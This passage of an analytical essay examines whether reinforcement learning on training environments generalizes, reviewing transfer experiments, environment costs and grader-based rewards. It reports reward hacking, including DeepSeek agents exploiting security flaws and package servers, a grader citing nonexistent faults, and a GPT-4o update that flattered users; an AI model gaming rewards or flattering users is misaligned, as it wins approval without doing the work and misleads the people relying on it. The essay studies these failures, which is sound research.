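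Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, according to a September 2025 report in The Information that Barber and Denain cite. At the usual prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. For comparison, WebText had more than 8 million documents, which OpenAI did not have to pay anyone to write. A billion dollars is still small compared with the cost of compute. Barber and Denain give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2026.

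Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that developers should pay more for each task. Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits if they agree. It assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at a task, that each attempt uses 500,000 tokens, and that a million tokens cost $15:

$$64 \times 0.5 \times \$15 = \$480$$

If the developer uses the task in five training runs, the compute costs $2,400. The company reasons that it would be foolish to spend that much on practising a bad $200 task. The reasoning is sound, but the result depends on the assumed cost of tokens and number of runs. A developer that could produce a million tokens for $5 would spend $800 over the five runs, or $160 if it used the task only once.

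Automation could make such prices irrelevant. *The Training Grounds* (2026), a survey of RL environments, cites an average cost of about $4 for environments that AI agents wrote in a system called AutoEnv. But a $4 environment may not be as good as a $20,000 one. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many website copies are buggy because people used AI carelessly to write them, and that a large number are useless.

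### How far tasks resemble web text

Radford, Wu and colleagues deliberately avoided "making assumptions about the tasks to be performed ahead of time" when they built WebText, GPT-2's training set, and the model learned some French even though they had tried to leave French out. An RL environment, by contrast, contains only what its maker put there. Makers also prefer tasks with answers that a program can check, so even a very large collection of environments may leave out whole areas of work. DeepSeek tries to bring in some natural variety by copying the tools that its employees and partners use in their daily work.

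The same paper also warned against building general ability out of separate tasks. It treated each combination of a dataset and an objective as a single example, and observed that machine learning systems usually need hundreds to thousands of examples to generalize well. The two most ambitious projects at the time had used 10 and 17 combinations. Amodei and his co-authors thought it would be very hard to create enough of them with the methods they had. An RL environment is such a combination, so Amodei now recommends an approach they once considered impractical.

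He has a good reason to have changed his mind, because AI agents can now do much of the work of building environments. DeepSeek's 1,827 general environments already fall within the range the paper mentioned. But they may not count as 1,827 separate examples. The same agent built them all by the same procedure, so they probably resemble each other more than 1,827 datasets by different people would.

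A model can also cheat in an environment, which it cannot do when it predicts existing text. Developers call this reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to it as the most important sign of an environment's quality. In a programming task, the model may find the solution in a later version of the same project. DeepSeek often saw its agents try to cheat, some by using newly discovered security flaws in the system software and others by getting answers from the servers that supply software packages. A model that learns to cheat gains reward without learning the skill, and more environments of the same quality would teach it more ways to cheat.

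RL also provides far less information per token than pre-training. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, then a grader that reports only success or failure provides, on average,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information per attempt. That is 0.81 bits if the model succeeds a quarter of the time and 0.14 bits if it succeeds 2% of the time, which is about the lowest rate that Barber and Denain's interviewees find useful. With Mechanize's figure of 500,000 tokens per attempt, the model gets less than one bit for half a million tokens of work. In pre-training, a model that gives each correct token a probability of one half gets one bit from every token, or 500,000 bits from the same amount of text. The comparison exaggerates the difference in value, since most of the information in text concerns incidental wording, while the reward tells the model whether its approach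 worked. Still, RL needs a great deal of compute to learn a little from each environment.

It is also uncertain whether developers will train one model on everything together, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. For the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as maths and programming, each with its own RL, then trained a single model to imitate more than ten of them. This replaced a stage of mixed RL, in which one model practised all kinds of task, and DeepSeek says the new method avoids the loss of performance that mixing often causes. Specialists that practise separately have less opportunity to find what their fields have in common. But DeepSeek was satisfied with mixed RL only one generation earlier, so it may have switched for convenience.

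RL has a large advantage over GPT-2's training because it starts from a pretrained model. GPT-2 began with random weights and had to learn English along with everything else. DeepSeek's V4 models had already been trained on at least 32 trillion tokens before RL began, and V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion. That text covers spreadsheets, travel bookings and accounting, so RL mainly has to teach the model to reliably use what it has already learned. A few thousand varied tasks might therefore improve such a model much more than a few thousand web pages could have improved GPT-2.

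The same advantage makes the analogy harder to test. If a model handles an unfamiliar program well after RL, it may have learned a general skill from its practice, or it may have read the program's manual during pre-training. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations by testing the model only after RL, even on tasks left out of the training, so they also need its scores from before RL.

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked what technical problem could still prevent superintelligence by 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the open-model developer Zyphra, answered that AI might become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment, but never generalize enough to close the gap between practice and real work. Patel's objection implies much the same future. Millidge thought this outcome unlikely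 because he already sees RL producing some generalization.

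## What experiments show about transfer from reinforcement learning

Researchers outside the big companies have tested how far RL generalizes by training small open models on some tasks and measuring their performance on others before and after training. The change in performance on those other tasks is called transfer, and it can be a gain or a loss. Researchers have also asked whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. This is a separate question from transfer, because a model might carry a habit it already had, such as checking its work, from maths into programming, or it might learn something new that helps only in maths.

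### RL compared with imitation

The usual alternative to RL is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples token by token. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) used both methods, with equal compute, to train copies of a model with 11 billion weights, and then changed the rules of the tasks.

One task was a card game in which the model has to make 24 from four cards, using each once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With the cards 2, 3, 4 and jack, 10 × 3 − 4 − 2 works under the old rule, but the new one requires something like (11 + 4 − 3) × 2. In the other task, the model followed directions through a city. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and then had to switch to "left" and "right". The researchers also made versions with images, where they changed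 the color of the card suits or moved the model from New York to other cities.

| Test | Before | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, new card values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation, new direction words (correct steps) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Card game with images, new suit color | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

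RL improved performance on the new tasks in every case, while imitation reduced it. But the new tasks were very similar to the old ones, and the RL model still failed 85% of the time on the card game with new values. RL also depended on imitation. Every run that applied RL to the original model without any imitation first failed, because the model gave long, rambling answers that the checker could not score. RL also could not restore the performance of a model that had already imitated its examples for too long.

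In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied transfer between fields much further apart than two versions of a card game, such as maths and conversation. They tested more than 20 public models that were good at maths and found that most had not carried their gains into other fields. The training method predicted transfer better than model size or family did, and models trained with RL transferred more. Because the models differed in many other ways, the researchers also trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths problems. One copy imitated a larger model's solutions, and the other was trained with RL using only the final answers.

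Both copies became much better at maths. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the RL copy rose from 29.7% to 40.6%, while the imitating copy fell to 21.9%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the RL copy stayed near 70%, while the imitating copy dropped from 69.2% to 42.3%. The imitating copy did slightly better on a planning test.

A likely reason is that RL trains the model on answers it wrote itself, so it changes the model less than imitation does. On one measure of how far training shifted the model's internal activity on maths problems, Huan and colleagues got 8.5 for RL and 19.2 for imitation. The words whose probabilities RL changed most included connecting words such as "but" and "so", which often mark a turn in an argument.

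### The same maths problems, different results

The scaling study by Cheng and colleagues used 48,000 maths problems from the training set of Huan and colleagues. One of its two base models, a Qwen model, was also the same, so the Qwen results are a useful check on Huan and colleagues' earlier ones. The other base model was Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model of similar size.

| Test | Huan and colleagues, before → after RL | Cheng and colleagues, before → after RL |
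|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 → 28.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 |

The second study also found gains in programming and science, but they were smaller. On the last two tests, its results went in the opposite direction from the first study's. On the planning test, both teams scored the trained model near 66%, but the first team scored the untrained model at 10.7% and the second scored it at 54.3%. Most of the first study's 55-point gain therefore probably came from how that team ran the test. For example, the grader may have rejected some of the untrained model's answers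 because of their format. A model that has learned to finish its answers properly will score better on many tests without being any better at planning.

After maths training, Qwen's and Gemma's scores moved in opposite directions on eight of 14 tests outside maths. Qwen gained about 12 points on planning and 5 on science questions, while Gemma lost about 4 and 2. On a test of calling software tools, Qwen fell from 30.9% to 22.7% and Gemma rose from 43.3% to 52.6%. Qwen improved on eight of the 14 tests and Gemma on four. The effects of maths training on one model family therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

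Some of these losses involve habits more than skills. Long working-out, for example, is useful in maths but did harm on a tool-use question that asked for five facts about axolotls. Before maths RL, the Qwen model made a single correct request to the right tool. Afterwards, it made the same request, then invented the rest of the exchange and repeated the request, so the grader marked the answer wrong.

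Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen on maths alone and another on maths and 5,000 coding problems. On CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, the second copy scored 30.2%, compared with 23.6% for the maths-only copy and 21.0% for the original model. The second copy did better than the maths-only copy on 11 of the 14 tests, including some that involve no code, such as planning and judging how long events last. Amodei would expect that from broader training. But tool use and instruction-following, which had already declined with maths training, declined slightly further when coding was added. The comparison again rests on single runs, and five of the 14 scores remained below the original model's.

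### One attempt or a thousand

All these scores are Pass@1, for a single attempt. Pass@N, which allows N attempts, can give a different picture. If the model solves problem *i* with probability *p*<sub>i</sub> and the test has *M* problems, then

$$\text{Pass@}N = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right]$$

Suppose a test has two problems. Before RL, a model solves the easy one in 30% of attempts and the hard one in 2%. After RL, it solves the easy one in 90% of attempts and never solves the hard one.

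| Attempts | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The last row shows that after RL the model could no longer solve a problem it had sometimes solved before. The first row alone would suggest only that RL had nearly tripled the model's ability.

Real models often behave like this, according to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after RL on maths, programming and problems with images. The RL models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the original models caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a maths test, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its RL version did. In a smaller experiment, the share of training problems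 solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during RL, while the share solved in 256 attempts fell.

Some correct answers could be lucky guesses when a model gets many attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. In a set of school maths problems, there were 25 that the original model had solved only very rarely, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was sound. Programming results followed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. The original models also already gave a high probability to the solutions that the RL models wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL helps a model find good answers faster, but that the original model limits which problems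 it can solve. Training a model to imitate a stronger one, by contrast, raised its score at every number of attempts.

According to Cheng and colleagues, *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported the opposite result, that prolonged RL widened the range of problems a model could solve. Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in their own models. The table gives their results for Qwen.

| Test | Attempts | Original | Maths RL | Maths and coding RL |
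|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoxNet | 1 | 3.8% | 9.9% | 11.2% |
| BoxNet | 1,024 | 34.0% | 51.0% | 67.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 1 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 44.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 1,024 | 90.0% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 31.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 1,024 | 76.7% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| CodeContests | 1 | 19.7% | 25.8% | 31.6% |
| CodeContests | 1,024 | 63.1% | 63.7% | 60.5% |

BoxNet comes from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, and the original model rarely solved it. Gains at 1,024 attempts tended to appear on tasks like this, where the model had the most room to improve. Gemma's score on BoxNet at 1,024 attempts also rose, from 16% to 30%, even though its score at one attempt fell slightly.

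The AIME rows deserve less attention than they usually get in this debate, because the differences are noise. Each contest year has 30 problems, and after maths RL the number solved fell from 27 to 25 in one year and rose from 23 to 25 in the other. Four problems changed between solved and unsolved, and for three of them the difference was between no correct attempts and one to three correct attempts out of 1,024.

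Results on individual programming problems are more convincing. In one, the task is to add up the differences between all pairs in a long list of numbers, which a program can do quickly if it sorts the list first. The original model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After RL on maths and coding, the model never solved it, because every program it wrote was too slow. On another problem, about switching on lamps, the same training raised the number of correct attempts from none to 74.

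### RL as a change in the choice of strategy

Cheng and colleagues explain these results with the same two-step model of training that they used for their scaling laws. If the language model picks a strategy *z* for a problem *x*, its chance of success is

$$R(x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,R(x,z)$$

where π(*z* | *x*) is the probability of picking the strategy and *R*(*x*, *z*) is the chance of getting the answer right with it. On a new problem that looks similar to the model, the preferences it learned from the training problems carry over, whether or not they suit it.

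Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that after long training the model picks only from the strategies that training favored, in the same relative proportions as before. Suppose that on a new problem a model chooses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and that only C works. If training favored B and C, the chance of choosing C doubles to 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 40%. If training favored A and B, the chance falls to zero and the model can no longer solve the problem. The same mechanism therefore produces transfer, forgetting, and gains or losses in Pass@N. It may also explain why imitation causes more forgetting than RL, since RL rewards every strategy that leads to a right answer, whereas imitation reinforces only the ones in the examples.

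To look for this in practice, the researchers collected answers from Qwen to 240 questions in maths, science and programming, 16 per question before maths RL and 16 after. An AI model labelled the main strategy in each answer without being told which version had written it. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy found in none of the original model's 16 answers to that question.

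The 12.7% may not reflect new abilities, because 16 answers are a small sample. A strategy that the original model used 5% of the time would have a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. In one programming question, 11 of the 16 answers after RL used binary search, a method that repeatedly halves a sorted list, while none of the original answers did. The original model must have used binary search rarely on that question, but it could already use the method, since it did so on other questions. The theory can't settle whether RL creates new abilities either, because it assumes a fixed set of strategies from the start.

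In November 2026, *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) still described it as an open debate whether RL gives models new abilities or reweights old ones. The distinction has limited bearing on Amodei's forecast, because most work that companies want to automate consists of steps that a pre-trained model can already do some of the time. A model that gets each step of a 50-step job right 70% of the time, independently of the others, finishes the job about once in 55 million attempts. If RL raises that to 95% per step, the model finishes about 8% of the time. Finishing the job is then, for practical purposes, a new ability, even though the model could already do each step some of the time. Yue and colleagues tested mostly short problems that a model answers in a single response, and they named interaction over many turns as one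 way RL might get past the limit they found.

The limit would matter more for discoveries, which may require a strategy that the original model would almost never try. It also makes RL depend more on pre-training than Amodei's talk of "the same scaling" suggests.

### Adding more environments

To test Amodei's claim about breadth, researchers have to vary the number of training environments and test the model in ones it has never seen. Training on one subject and testing on another doesn't quite do this. Several teams varied the number of environments in 2026, but they didn't all mean the same thing by it. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) criticizes the use of "environment scaling" for three different things: making more attempts at fixed tasks, adding tasks under the same rules, and building new worlds with different rules. Only the third is close to what Amodei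 means.

Most of what a model learns from RL in one environment evidently doesn't transfer to others. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), training in AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, raised a model's score there by about 79 points for a model with 3 billion weights and about 65 for one with 7 billion. On average, models trained in one environment gained only 3.3 to 3.4 points in others, and sometimes they got worse.

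Training on more environments improves transfer. *RLVE* (2025) introduced 400 environments with automatically checked answers and found that larger training collections consistently improved results on environments left out of training. *Agent-World* (2026), from Renmin University and ByteDance, used up to 1,978 environments built around real databases and tools. The average score on outside tests of tool use rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them, and most of the gain came from the first 500. Part of the gain must come from the model learning to use tools at all, since the baseline had no training of this kind.

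He, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test of variety itself in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models with 4 to 14 billion weights and increased one ingredient at a time. They measured loss as −ln *p*, where *p* is the success rate on the test, and fitted the pre-training formula to each ingredient, with the amount of that ingredient in place of compute. The last column below converts the exponent α into the share of the avoidable loss that a tenfold increase in the ingredient removes.

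| Ingredient | α | Avoidable loss removed by ten times more |
|---|---|---|
| New worlds (code projects, apps or websites) | 0.44 | 64% |
| New tools or rules within a world | 0.28 | 48% |
| New tasks | 0.26 | 45% |
| More attempts at the same tasks | 0.11 | 22% |

In the most direct comparison, all the models learned programming from 64 environments with the same compute. A model trained on 64 variations of a single code project solved 18.0% of tasks in projects it had never seen, while one trained on eight variations of each of eight projects solved 26.1%. The team also found that adding tasks did almost nothing when there were few environments. Adding tasks and environments together helped more than adding attempts in every model and field they tried.

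This is good evidence for Amodei, and the best on this question so far, but it covers only how a model trained on code projects does on new code projects. It doesn't show that a model trained on software and websites would improve at, say, auditing. In these experiments, new worlds were the best way to spend money only if they cost no more than roughly $40 each, and the researchers think a real code project with working tests may well cost more than that. Website copies sell for about $20,000, as noted earlier. A company with far more compute faces different trade-offs and would have to redo the calculation with its own costs.

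Other studies support the same conclusion with weaker numbers. *Forge* (2026) calls it a "striking finding" that training on ten kinds of optimization problem beats training on three, but the scores outside the training field were 53.6 and 53.0, respectively. In *Stratagem* (2026), a model trained on several games outscored models trained on one game on six of nine tests. The largest gain was 6.7 points on AIME, which is two problems out of 30. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports diminishing returns because going from 50 environments to 75 helped more than going from 75 to 85, but adding 10 environments would be expected to help less than adding 25 even if returns were constant.

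In *GlyphBench* (2026), training on games also transferred to puzzles about as well as training on maths did. The original model scored 56.0% on 3,100 Reasoning Gym problems. RL on code raised that to 59.0%, RL on maths to 62.3%, and RL on a mixture of games to 63.5%. The 1.2-point gap between games and maths is about what chance would produce with that many problems. The more notable result is that three such different kinds of training all helped.

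### When more environments hurt

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, found that training on more environments can reduce success in unseen ones, which Amodei would not have predicted. They built 200 environments in which a model has to act on what it sees in images, and varied how many it trained on while keeping total compute fixed. Success in unseen environments peaked at 36.4% with 60 training environments and was 23.6% with 160.

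Performance seems to have suffered partly because compute was fixed, so each additional environment left less practice for the others. The environments also seem to have interfered with one another, because a change to the weights that helped in one could hurt in another. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the images with written descriptions of the same scenes, most of this interference disappeared. A single model trained on a mixture then did only 1.3% worse than separate specialists, compared with 10.7% worse with images. So the environments were mostly compatible, and the interference arose because the model was small, with about 4 billion weights, and often misread the images.

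The team worked out which abilities each environment exercised and picked 30 environments that together covered all 72 abilities with little overlap or conflict. Training on those 30 could beat training on the full set. This is compatible with a sensible version of Amodei's view, in which breadth means a range of abilities, but the number of environments a company buys is a poor measure of that range.

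### From small models to frontier training

In experiments with small open models, researchers know what they trained the model on, can test it before and after, and can change one thing at a time. No company has published a test of that kind on its best model. The small experiments are enough to show that RL teaches more than the exact tasks it uses, but that training on one subject does not reliably improve everything else.

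They are much less useful for predicting how much transfer a frontier company gets. The largest training runs by He and colleagues used about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, while the speculative estimate for Claude Mythos Preview mentioned earlier was 10²⁷. If RL accounted for a tenth of that, it used more than a million times as much compute as those runs. He and colleagues forecast 51.7% for a run with a larger model and four times the compute of the runs they had fitted, and the actual result was 51.3%. They leave frontier scale to future work.

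Experiments on small models probably understate the benefit of variety. In *EnvScaler* (2026), RL seemed to work better in larger models, which suggests that small ones explore too poorly to find strategies that carry over to new environments. In He and colleagues' maths and code experiments, the exponent for environments rose slightly with model size, from 0.38 to 0.43, though the differences are within the margin of error. But a frontier model already does well on most things before RL, so transfer has less room to improve its scores on ordinary tests.

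In November 2026, Mehta and Chen published a somewhat larger experiment in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*. They used an Nvidia model with 120 billion weights, 12 billion of them active at a time, and trained a separate copy on each of five sets of tasks. They work for Surge AI, which makes the training tasks, so they have an interest in good results.

The copy that practised answering questions about PDF documents gained 8.0 points on AutomationBench, a test of office work with software tools, although it had never trained with such tools. It had learned to look at the evidence before acting, and now opened the spreadsheets more often. The copy trained on tool use gained 12.7 points on the same test. However, the document copy broke the rules in 40.0% of tasks, up from 34.7% before its training, while the tool-use copy broke them less often than before.

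Transfer was sometimes weaker between much more similar tasks or setups. The copy trained on software engineering gained 5.2 points on SWE-bench Pro V2 but showed no measurable gain on the closely related SWE-bench Verified. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, it gained 6.3 points in the software it had trained with and 1.6 in a different program, though that difference could be due to chance. The copy trained on charts gained 11.2 points on a chart test when it could run code and almost nothing when it could not.

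Mehta and Chen trained each copy on one set of tasks, so they did not test whether training one copy on all five sets would have closed these gaps. That experiment would be fairly cheap to run and would test Amodei's claim more directly than anything yet published on a model of this size.

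## Tasks whose results are hard to check

Researchers who study transfer mostly test models on tasks that a program can score. Much of the work people want from AI cannot be scored this way, and Amodei told Patel that this was his "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty". His examples were planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR (the basis of a gene-editing method) and writing a novel.

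Each example is hard to check for a different reason. A Mars mission has a clear result, but it comes years later and the attempt costs too much to repeat. Biologists can confirm a discovery like CRISPR in the laboratory, but nobody could have written a test for it before someone had the idea. Readers of a novel may never agree on how good it is.

### Patel's objection

Patel thought Amodei's emphasis on verification suggested a lack of faith in generalization. People get good at things with or without clear feedback, he said, so a model that learned in a general way should too. Amodei replied that generalization was the reason he was almost sure of success. He said Anthropic was already seeing "substantial generalization" from tasks that can be checked to tasks that can't.

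Patel pointed out that Amodei still seemed to expect faster progress in some fields than in others. Amodei agreed, and described a possible failure in which models master everything verifiable and many of those skills carry over to tasks that are hard to verify, but the models do not "fully color in the other side of the box".

People also learn faster when feedback is quick and clear, which weakens Patel's comparison with them. A chess player, for example, can improve more reliably than someone who picks shares. Uneven progress is therefore compatible with a general ability to learn. But Amodei gave no example or measurement of the transfer he described. Anthropic also trains its models on human preferences and written principles, so a Claude model that became better at essays might have improved because of that training. Outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from practice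 at maths and code.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the interview that month, mostly sided with Amodei. He thought a model needs verification for the tasks it practises, but that the skills it learns often carry over to other tasks, though less well. He also thought more work is checkable than people assume, because many large tasks are made up mostly of checkable parts. For example, a program can determine whether a plan for a Mars mission includes enough fuel and food, but not how much danger to the crew is acceptable.

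### Whether coding needs transfer

Patel doubted that AI could automate even software engineering if generalization was weak, because engineers also do things like write long memos about their vision. Amodei said that writing such memos was the company's job, not the engineer's, but conceded that engineers write design documents. He added that he was deliberately claiming less than he believed, and said, "We're already almost there for software engineering."

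Patel asked what he was measuring. Compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, already write all the lines that a computer runs, he noted, and that says little about productivity. Amodei agreed and set out a series of milestones:

1. Models write 90% of the lines of code.
2. Models write all of them.
3. Models do 90% of engineers' tasks from end to end, including setting up computing clusters, testing features and writing memos.
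4. Models do all of today's tasks, while engineers move on to managing and other higher-level work.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

The third milestone includes memos, so by Amodei's definition software engineering isn't entirely verifiable. Patel was right that automating it requires some transfer or another way to train judgement. It probably requires much less than writing a good novel does, because engineers can soon test their judgement by seeing whether the program works.

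The remaining human work also limits how much faster a company gets. If AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor *s*, the speed-up for the whole job is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Under Amdahl's law, which Amodei mentioned to Patel, the parts of a job that don't get faster limit how much faster the whole job can go. Suppose an engineer spends 40% of the day writing code. If AI makes that part ten times faster, the whole job goes 1.56 times faster, and if code were instant, it would go 1.67 times faster. Larger gains have to come from speeding up the other work, such as deciding what to build, reviewing it and explaining it.

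### Transfer or direct reward

In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Toner asked where else developers could grade answers automatically, and how far gains on graded tasks would carry over to others. These questions correspond to two ways of improving a model at work that is hard to check. Developers can have people or another model judge the work and use those judgements as rewards, or they can train the model on checkable tasks and rely on the gains carrying over.

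Nobody seems to have measured how much less efficient transfer is than direct training at large scale. In the forum discussion *Is there a ‘generalization barrier’ between easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify tasks*, one commenter guessed that a model needs three to ten times as many samples to match direct training through transfer, for example by practising olympiad problems to get better at judging which of two proofs is clearer. The commenter warned that the multiplier would not stay constant. If the guess were right and scores rose at the slope on OpenAI's charts, a model would be 7 to 15 points behind on the hard-to-check task, a serious lag that would not stop it from improving.

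As an example of direct reward, suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and the model has to write a design document for a fix.

1. An engineer writes criteria worth ten points. The document should identify the cause (3), propose a fix that would work (3), explain how to undo the change (2), give a reason for rejecting an alternative (1) and be clear to a newcomer (1).
2. The model writes four documents.
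3. A second model, the grader, decides which criteria each document meets. The scores are 8, 5, 3 and 4, so the average is 5.
4. The training process subtracts the average, as in the divisor problem, which leaves +3, 0, −2 and −1. It then makes the wording of the first document more probable and that of the last two less probable.

Suppose the model also writes a fifth document, which is very clearly written but gives a plausible, wrong cause. It describes a fix for that cause and includes an assurance that "standard procedures" can undo the change, along with a rejected alternative that nobody would consider. A grader without access to the shop's payment records may give it all ten points. The average would then rise to 6, so the best honest document would get +2 and the useless one +4, and training would reinforce the useless one more strongly.

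Even a grader whose mistakes are random causes trouble. If the score is true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve, the share of an apparent improvement that is real is on average

$$\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where σ<sub>Q</sub> is the spread in quality between documents and σ<sub>e</sub> is the spread of the grader's errors. If the errors vary half as much as quality does, 80% of the apparent improvement is real. If they vary equally, only half is. As the model improves, its documents become more alike in quality while the grader stays as unreliable as before, so a growing share of what training rewards is error.

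Better criteria help, but people often can't write them in advance. An AI Engineer (2026) guide to a talk by Will Brown, who leads applied research at the AI company Prime Intellect, describes tasks where people can recognize good work afterwards but can't specify it beforehand. A reader of the design document might notice at once that the fix would break refunds, even though none of the criteria cover refunds. The remedies Brown discusses in *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* include learning from code changes that people actually made.

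### Results with graders

Gunjal and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model on medical questions by having another model grade each answer against a checklist for that question. On HealthBench, a test that OpenAI built with physicians, the trained model scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than one trained with a single overall mark for each answer.

DeepSeek used a similar method for maths proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). Proof-checking software can't check a proof written in ordinary prose, so the company trained a grader to mark each one 0, 0.5 or 1 against written criteria, and used the marks to train a model that writes proofs. The grader's training had a loophole too, since it could give the right mark while citing faults that didn't exist. DeepSeek used another model to check whether the faults were real, and included those checks in the grader's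 training. With a lot of inference compute, the proof writer scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a notoriously hard contest for university students. Proofs are a favorable case for this method, though, because mathematicians usually agree about whether a proof is correct.

Human ratings can also reward the wrong behavior. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later said this had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. The ratings accurately recorded what users liked, which included some answers that were bad for them.

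### Tasks that are checkable but hard to practise

Patel has since argued, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), that it isn't enough for a task to be checkable. It must also be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many identical attempts in parallel and start again at will. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had made a similar point in a passage that Willison (2025) reposted, writing that an environment should allow fresh starts, many attempts and an automatic reward.

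Patel's example was computer use, where he thought progress had been much slower than in coding, even though it is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item from a shop. He explained that a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a code project, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents that kept trying the same checkout. His explanation is plausible, but it is debatable whether progress has been slow. Amodei had told him in February that scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from perhaps 15% to 65–70% in a year and a quarter. Patel also expects AI to become good enough at coding to build copies of such websites itself.

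He was more worried about building a business, winning a court case or helping a candidate win an election. These all have results, some very clear, but they may take years, and nobody can rerun an election a thousand times to find out which decision won it. Developers are betting that a model with enough practice in simulated tasks will handle such work anyway. Patel called that an open empirical question and asked whether spending a trillion dollars on environments instead of billions would be enough.

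Amodei had said that a model may do worse on long inputs if it trained only on short ones. Patel took this as a sign that practice on short tasks may not prepare a model for long ones, though he admitted he might be reading too much into it. He probably was, because Amodei was talking about how much text a model can use at once, and a model can fail at that for technical reasons that have little to do with planning or judgement.

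### One curve or several

In *When AI builds itself* (4 June 2026), Anthropic made a broader claim than Amodei had. It wrote that every capability it could measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, had "so far followed the same curve". It considered the possibility that progress will stall because more compute and data can't produce good judgement, but thought this unlikely. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Axios that he expected progress to speed up (*Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026). Toby Ord disputed the claim about a single curve the same month.

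Anthropic's own figures give some reason for doubt:

| Ability | Earlier | Later | Who or what judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making training code run faster | about 3 times (May 2025) | about 52 times (April 2026) | A timer and fixed correctness checks |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% (about November 2025) | 76% (May 2026) | A Claude model |
| Choosing a better next step than a researcher did | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) | A Claude model |
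| Quality of code | Somewhat worse than people's (late 2025) | About equal (mid-2026) | Staff opinion, which was divided |

All four measures improved, but they have no common unit, so "the same curve" can mean little more than that they all kept rising. The percentages are easier to compare as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds of success on open-ended tasks rose about ninefold in six months, while the odds of choosing a better next step rose only 1.7-fold in five months.

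The last of these is the closest to research judgement but is also the weakest evidence. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Because the researchers had made a poor choice each time, a score of 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than they do, as Anthropic acknowledges. With 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points.

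The 76% figure has a different weakness. The judge counted a session as successful if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections, so it may have missed mistakes that the user also missed. The improvement is too large to dismiss for this reason, but the judge could share some of Claude's blind spots.

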